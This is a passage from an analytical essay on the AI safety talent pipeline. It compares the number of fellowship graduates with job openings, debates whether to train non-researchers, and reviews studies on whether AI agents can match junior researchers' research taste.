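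*New talent is coming to AI safety* found a similar reluctance to take risks in a separate set of 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people on the hiring side. It describes organisations that receive hundreds of applications for a post, 670 in one case, and still leave it empty for months. A senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. These difficulties suggest that some posts stay empty because of how organisations hire as well as who applies. They don't show that the field is turning away people who could supervise alignment research, because most of these professionals came from areas such as policy, law, operations and technology.

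### Two thousand fellows and a few hundred openings

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026, and the highest estimate is 2,500. Both are plausible. MATS has three cohorts a year of roughly 100 people, and SPAR expected to take more than 500 in its latest round. If SPAR runs two rounds of that size, the two programmes account for about 1,300 people. The 20 or so other programmes would then need to average about 35 people each to reach a total of 2,000, or 60 each to reach 2,500.

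The number of openings is much smaller. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. It tagged 1,571 of them as needing research skills, and 414 of those as needing policy skills too, which leaves 1,157 for mainly technical research, or about 390 a year. McAleese's headcount points to an even smaller number, a net gain of little more than 100 technical posts a year between 2022 and 2025, though organisations also had to replace people who left.

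So the programmes may be training about five people for every advertised technical research post. Competition could be milder than this, because many SPAR participants are still students, some people do several fellowships, and others start doctorates or live on grants. Organisations also fill posts they never advertise, and one advert can lead to several hires. But fellows aren't the only applicants, and the ratio is high enough that many fellows must fail to get a post. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls the result an "employment marketplace failure", in which skilled people who want to work can't find a role.

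Data on the seniority of job openings look contradictory. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025) found that most roles were for people with one to nine years' experience, and that these roles had grown the most. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covered 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people at the start of their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title.

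Part of the difference comes from definitions. A job that asks for three years' experience is classed as junior in the first count but as out of reach for a beginner in the second. The 2026 sample is tiny, and its senior titles include chiefs of staff and directors as well as researchers. Both sources note that organisations often fill senior posts without advertising them, so the demand for senior people is probably greater than either suggests.

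MATS's 75% placement rate is compatible with a shortage of posts. Its fellows are among the strongest applicants, they leave with references that employers trust, and the rate seems to include people on grants and in doctoral programmes. The shortage probably mostly affects graduates of less selective programmes.

### Should the routes train people for other jobs?

*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, August 2025) argued that the field was training the wrong mix of people. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable skills to recruit for.

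Clay thought this imbalance reinforced itself. Newcomers see research fellowships and conclude that research is the way to contribute. The fellowships then select for research ability, and their alumni find it easier to convince employers that they care about the mission, even for jobs in management or advocacy. Someone at the 94th percentile in research might be at the 99th in government work, but would drop out before anyone noticed that strength.

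A commenter with long experience of hiring disputed the last step. Clay had imagined two candidates for a management job: a MATS graduate promoted from research and a manager with an MBA who had moved into AI safety. The commenter would choose the researcher, because a technical person can learn to manage people adequately, while a manager without technical understanding can't set a research team's priorities. Clay replied that this had changed his mind. The objection is convincing for people who run research teams, but less so for lobbyists, journalists or finance directors. The survey is also weak evidence for the wider claim, since it covered the needs of effective altruism as a whole.

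Other jobs matter to alignment research partly because they determine how many research posts exist. Kidd says that a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits the field's growth and has made the job market extremely selective. A founder who creates ten research posts may therefore do more for the field than one more applicant for those posts. Programmes have started to respond. MATS opened its founding track to field-builders as well as founders, and Constellation and Kairos started a separate residency for field-builders.

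Bergal, of Coefficient Giving, goes further and argues that recruiting and training others is still badly undervalued. She says that spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of their career probably achieves more than spending that time on research. She thinks many of the people whom Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are only just hiring could found or help lead a recruitment organisation, and would do more good there. Shlegeris, of Redwood, wasn't sure how many of them could, but agreed that those who could should strongly consider it.

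Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, largely to such organisations, so she is defending her own work. She also says she has no rigorous way to compare recruitment with research. Her argument is strongest when the friend is a senior researcher, who would supervise others as well as do research. If the friend is an undergraduate, the benefit depends on whether anyone will have time to train them and money to employ them. Recruitment could be undervalued even while the field has too many junior applicants, as long as recruiters focus on the people the field lacks.

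### Will AI agents do the junior work?

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They thought AI tools helped senior engineers more, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. They expected research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, to keep its value. How soon juniors lose work to AI therefore depends partly on how well models can make these judgements.

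Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this directly for AI safety in *TASTE*. They had a model write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much weight to how well each answered it.

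The human score is less impressive than it looks. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety and came from MATS and Constellation, so many resembled the people these programmes produce. They agreed with each other only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and selected the confident judgements. A junior researcher's taste may therefore be better than a model's in clear cases but of little use in others.

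Newer models have done much better at a narrower task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed research problems, including one on making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each participant chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average human's cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months. But the problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which much alignment research lacks.

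Models are weaker when they have to choose the problem themselves. In *rTaste* (October 2026), Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers on language models. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices were better than random picks, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the experiment each model had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with papers that human researchers later published, and experts thought the models' ideas less likely to succeed. Models are unreliable even at spotting errors. In *Tampered ML* (2026), by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 picked the sound experiment over a subtly flawed version 77.9% of the time.

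Agents can already do some alignment research from start to finish. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents developed training methods to fix ten known kinds of misbehaviour in a model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and eight hours is very little time to develop a new method. Still, testing many fixes for a well-defined problem is the sort of project a mentor might once have given a fellow.

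These results suggest that juniors who carry out someone else's agenda will lose work to agents first, perhaps sooner than the employers expected. Anthropic (2026) still judged Claude Fable 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers, and Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. A junior who can choose good questions and check an agent's work might become more valuable, because one person could then run many more experiments. Agents are a bigger threat to programmes that mostly teach people to implement experiments than to those that teach people to choose them.

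Demand for fellows hasn't collapsed yet. MATS expanded in 2026, and both Baig and Ebadian did their work on the Anthropic fellowship. But most mentors give their fellows time and don't pay their salaries, so they might keep accepting fellows after employers have stopped creating junior posts. If organisations stop hiring juniors, they will lose the usual way of producing senior researchers. That will matter a great deal unless AI has overtaken human researchers within ten years.

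### Graduates who make AI more capable

Among MATS's early alumni and Clay's sample of fellows, between 1.4% and 4.5% moved to capabilities work. Clay's estimate, at the top of that range, may include people in policy or operations who don't build models. Both sources also predate the much larger cohorts of 2026. If 4% of a year's 2,000 trainees moved to capabilities work, that would be 80 people.

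That figure should be compared with the number of researchers a programme adds, rather than with a placement rate of 75%, which makes it look small. The invented fellowship of 100 people added a net 10 researchers. Suppose four others took capabilities jobs. If they did so because of what they learned and whom they met there, and each did two and a half times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the harm would cancel out the benefit of the 10 added researchers. If all four were engineers who would have taken such jobs anyway, the fellowship would have done no harm in this way. Programmes could ask applicants which jobs they are considering, and later check who took a different kind of job.

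Job titles also don't show all the possible harm. A safety researcher can transfer to another team years later, and methods for making models follow instructions have also made those models more commercially useful. Bergal accepts that recruitment can also do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks the benefits have far outweighed these harms, but offers this as a personal judgement.

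### Applicants who give up

Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant to MATS reports spending 22 hours: four on the general application, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If everyone who reached the corresponding stages for summer 2026 had spent that long on the general application, the mentor applications and the work test, the total would have been about 20,800 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work, to fill 126 places. However, applicants can reuse their answers elsewhere.

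Clay says he expected to move on fairly easily after completing a selective fellowship for school-age students, but he spent six months applying for one fellowship after another without success. He reports that people in the field call applicants like him "bycatch", the fishing industry's word for unwanted animals caught in a net. A commenter replied that the normal path is to take an introductory course, try a less competitive programme such as SPAR, and then apply again. Another pointed out that SPAR, which now rejects about eleven of every twelve applicants, was no longer less competitive.

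Many people do persist, since about a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. But nobody has published how many people were rejected once and never tried again, or what they did instead. The Dutch scientists who narrowly missed a grant were less likely to apply for the next one, so a similar effect among alignment applicants would not be surprising.

When there are too few posts, most of these departures do the field little harm, and some people will be happier and more useful elsewhere. The field loses more when someone leaves whom a programme misjudged, or who would have been ready a year later. Selection is unreliable enough that this must sometimes happen. Few rejected applicants can tell whether they are in this group, because rejections usually give no reasons. Seven of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* named better feedback as one of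 the field's biggest opportunities, and at least one organisation has tried sending general feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage. With little effort, programmes could do more for near-miss applicants by telling them how close they came and, with their permission, passing their applications to other programmes.
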